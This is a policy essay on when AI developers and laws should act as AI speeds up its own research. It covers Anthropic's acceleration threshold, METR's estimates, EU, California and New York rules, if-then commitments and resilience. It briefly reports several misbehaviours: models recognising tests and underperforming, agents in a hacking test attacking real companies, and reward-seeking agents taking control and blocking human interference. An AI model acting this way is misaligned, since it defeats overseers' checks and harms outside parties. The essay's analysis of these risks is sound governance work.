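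This is a higher bar than doubling each researcher's output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if staff worked four times as fast, progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast, partly because they would still share the same computers.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, and METR's figure from the private version was 1.97. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its line by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned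 towards thinking it had not.

METR's range for October ran from 1.3 to 3, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to support a decision. A company that must act at 2 but not at 1.97 is treating the number as much more precise than it is.

Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' October assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the line "has already been crossed". The researchers who leaned the other way were judging the situation in July, so their view does not contradict hers.

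Anthropic reached a similar view within days. On 2 November, it said in the documents for its planned share sale that it might soon meet the threshold. On 9 November, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, but that it was uncertain about this. On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

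Cotra's reading is therefore well supported, but outsiders can't check the forecasts behind Anthropic's decision. Anthropic removed forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment and hasn't said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

The timing is less reassuring than the outcome, because Anthropic's benchmark scores began to rise faster around October 2025, about 13 months before it declared the threshold met. The company has told investors that it failed in the past to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* also reports the company's warning that development may become too fast for it to build and test the necessary safety measures. Allowing expectations to trigger the threshold helps with this, because a benchmark trend reflects research finished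 months earlier.

Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development at the threshold, use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff and models, and carry out ambitious security research. It also plans to examine its models' alignment systematically, including through tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On 10 November, though, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promising a report that would include new safety and security steps. If a step takes a year to build, the timing rule implies that the company should have started it in about November 2025, just after the trend changed.

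### What the law requires, and when

Laws in the European Union, California and New York now cover the most capable models. They mainly require developers to assess risks, publish their plans and report incidents. None requires developers to get a licence before training a model.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, so the notice may be due before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. But they apply to models that a company places on the European market, so they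 may not cover a research model like Internal Model 1.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. They must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks that internal use of their models might cause. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

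New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature later amended, is due to take effect in January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

These reporting periods start only when a developer realises that something has happened. OpenAI's late-May signs came about eight weeks before anyone connected them to a serious incident, so a shorter reporting period would have made little difference. A three-month summary of internal risks would also be slow, because at the current pace the time horizon nearly doubles in that time. The laws would have more effect before release if they required developers to monitor training runs continuously, as OpenAI now requires of itself.

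### Waiting for evidence

Companies' capability thresholds are versions of what Holden Karnofsky called if-then commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections in place, or delay development or deployment until they are ready. For example, if a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to make the model's weights very hard to steal. These commitments are attractive because people who disagree about the danger can still agree to them. Anyone who expects the capability to arrive late, or never, also expects the commitment to put little burden on developers.

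This works only if the developer notices in time that the "if" condition has been met. Models can recognise tests and underperform on them, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Anthropic took about a year to conclude that it had reached its threshold. To deal with such problems, Karnofsky proposes simpler tests that trigger well before the real danger. The trigger table shows that this margin has to be very large when growth is fast and safety measures are slow to build. A commitment with a tenfold margin will often trigger for models that turn out to be harmless, so it loses some of its appeal to people who doubt the danger.

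### Setting limits before building

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that testing some AI systems after they are built is too late. They are concerned about agents trained with RL to plan over long periods and get as much reward as possible. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have a reason to take control of its reward and stop people from interfering. A test that gave it a real chance to do so could cause a disaster, but if the test gave it no real chance, the agent might recognise the test and behave well. Cohen and colleagues therefore want governments to stop developers from building such agents. Regulators would identify them by the resources used to train them, such as computing power, rather than by testing.

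The July incident supports part of this argument, because the test itself caused the harm. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents attacked a real company. But OpenAI had left out protections it already used elsewhere, and its estimates suggest that these would have made the test much safer. Because this test was careless, it doesn't settle whether companies could safely test much more capable agents.

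It is also hard to decide where to set the limit. Companies already train agents on longer and longer tasks, and hacking ability seems to have grown partly out of ordinary programming. A limit on computing power is easy to check before training starts, but it would stop some harmless models and miss dangerous ones that needed less computing power. The argument also depends on agents caring about reward over long periods. Qi and colleagues found no sign that their deliberately corrupted model sought reward beyond its current task. That could change as tasks get longer, so it would be sensible for regulators to track the length of training tasks as well as computing power.

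### Making society more resilient

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on preparing society. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast AI's effects arrive. They call for institutional reform and regard resilience as the most neglected defence.

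Resilience measures work even if nobody detects when a model crosses a capability threshold. A hospital that changes its default passwords is safer whether an attacker uses a frontier model, an open model or no model at all. Britain's cyber agency found that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it saw this autumn. These measures also protect against models from developers that ignore their own commitments.

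But resilience is slow to build. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models first applied more than four years later. By the timing rule, work that takes this long has to start regardless of the latest test results. Resilience also helps least when an agent is inside the company that trained it. The agents in July used previously unknown flaws against Hugging Face and OpenAI, both of which employ skilled engineers. If AI research speeds up sharply, the important changes could happen inside a few laboratories before outside institutions have time to adapt.

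There is a stronger case for combining these approaches than for using any one alone. Resilience takes the longest to build, so that work has to start first. Thresholds with wide margins can determine when a company needs stricter security and monitoring, as long as the thresholds apply from the start of training. Limits on building a model make the most sense if the developer can't show that it could contain the model during a test.

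### The cost of acting early or late

Acting early can slow development, and a measure designed too early may guard against the wrong thing. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It described the cost and the delay to its research as significant. Safety work also competes with development for computing power. Anthropic gave safety 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company told investors that it needs a steady stream of new models to stay competitive.

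A restriction on one model may not slow a company down much. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, it used 59% fewer processors for Astra-class models, but its use of processors for other models rose enough to make up about 85% of the difference. Those figures imply that its total processor use fell by only about 2%. The restriction may have made Astra safer to work on, but it gave safety research almost no extra time to catch up with AI development as a whole.

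Acting late is worse when people can't undo the harm. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, and OpenAI could isolate Internal Model 1, but nobody could recall a dangerous model's weights once they had spread across the internet.

A simple calculation shows how to balance the two. Suppose that each month a measure is ready too early costs E, and each month it is ready too late costs L. Let F be the probability that the danger arrives before the planned date. Moving the date back by a month then saves E with probability 1 − F and costs an extra L with probability F. The two effects balance when

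F = E / (E + L)

If a month's lateness costs nine times as much as a month's earliness, the planner should accept only a 10% chance of being late.

If the waits of 7, 19 and 26 months are equally likely, planning for their average of about 17 months would leave a one-in-three chance of being late. The best plan is then to be ready within 7 months whenever being late is more than twice as bad as being early. A manager who thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is probably large should still plan for the chance that it is small, unless being late would do little harm.

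Competition makes it harder for a single company to act early. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked for both a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). But Anthropic will not slow its development alone, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed an industry-wide slowdown.

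Monitoring every training run, letting agents give up on impossible tasks and naming someone who can stop a run are small burdens on a company compared with a long pause, so it has no good reason to wait for its rivals before adopting them. A pause long enough to matter, however, would have to cover several companies and limit their total computing power as well as their work on particular models.
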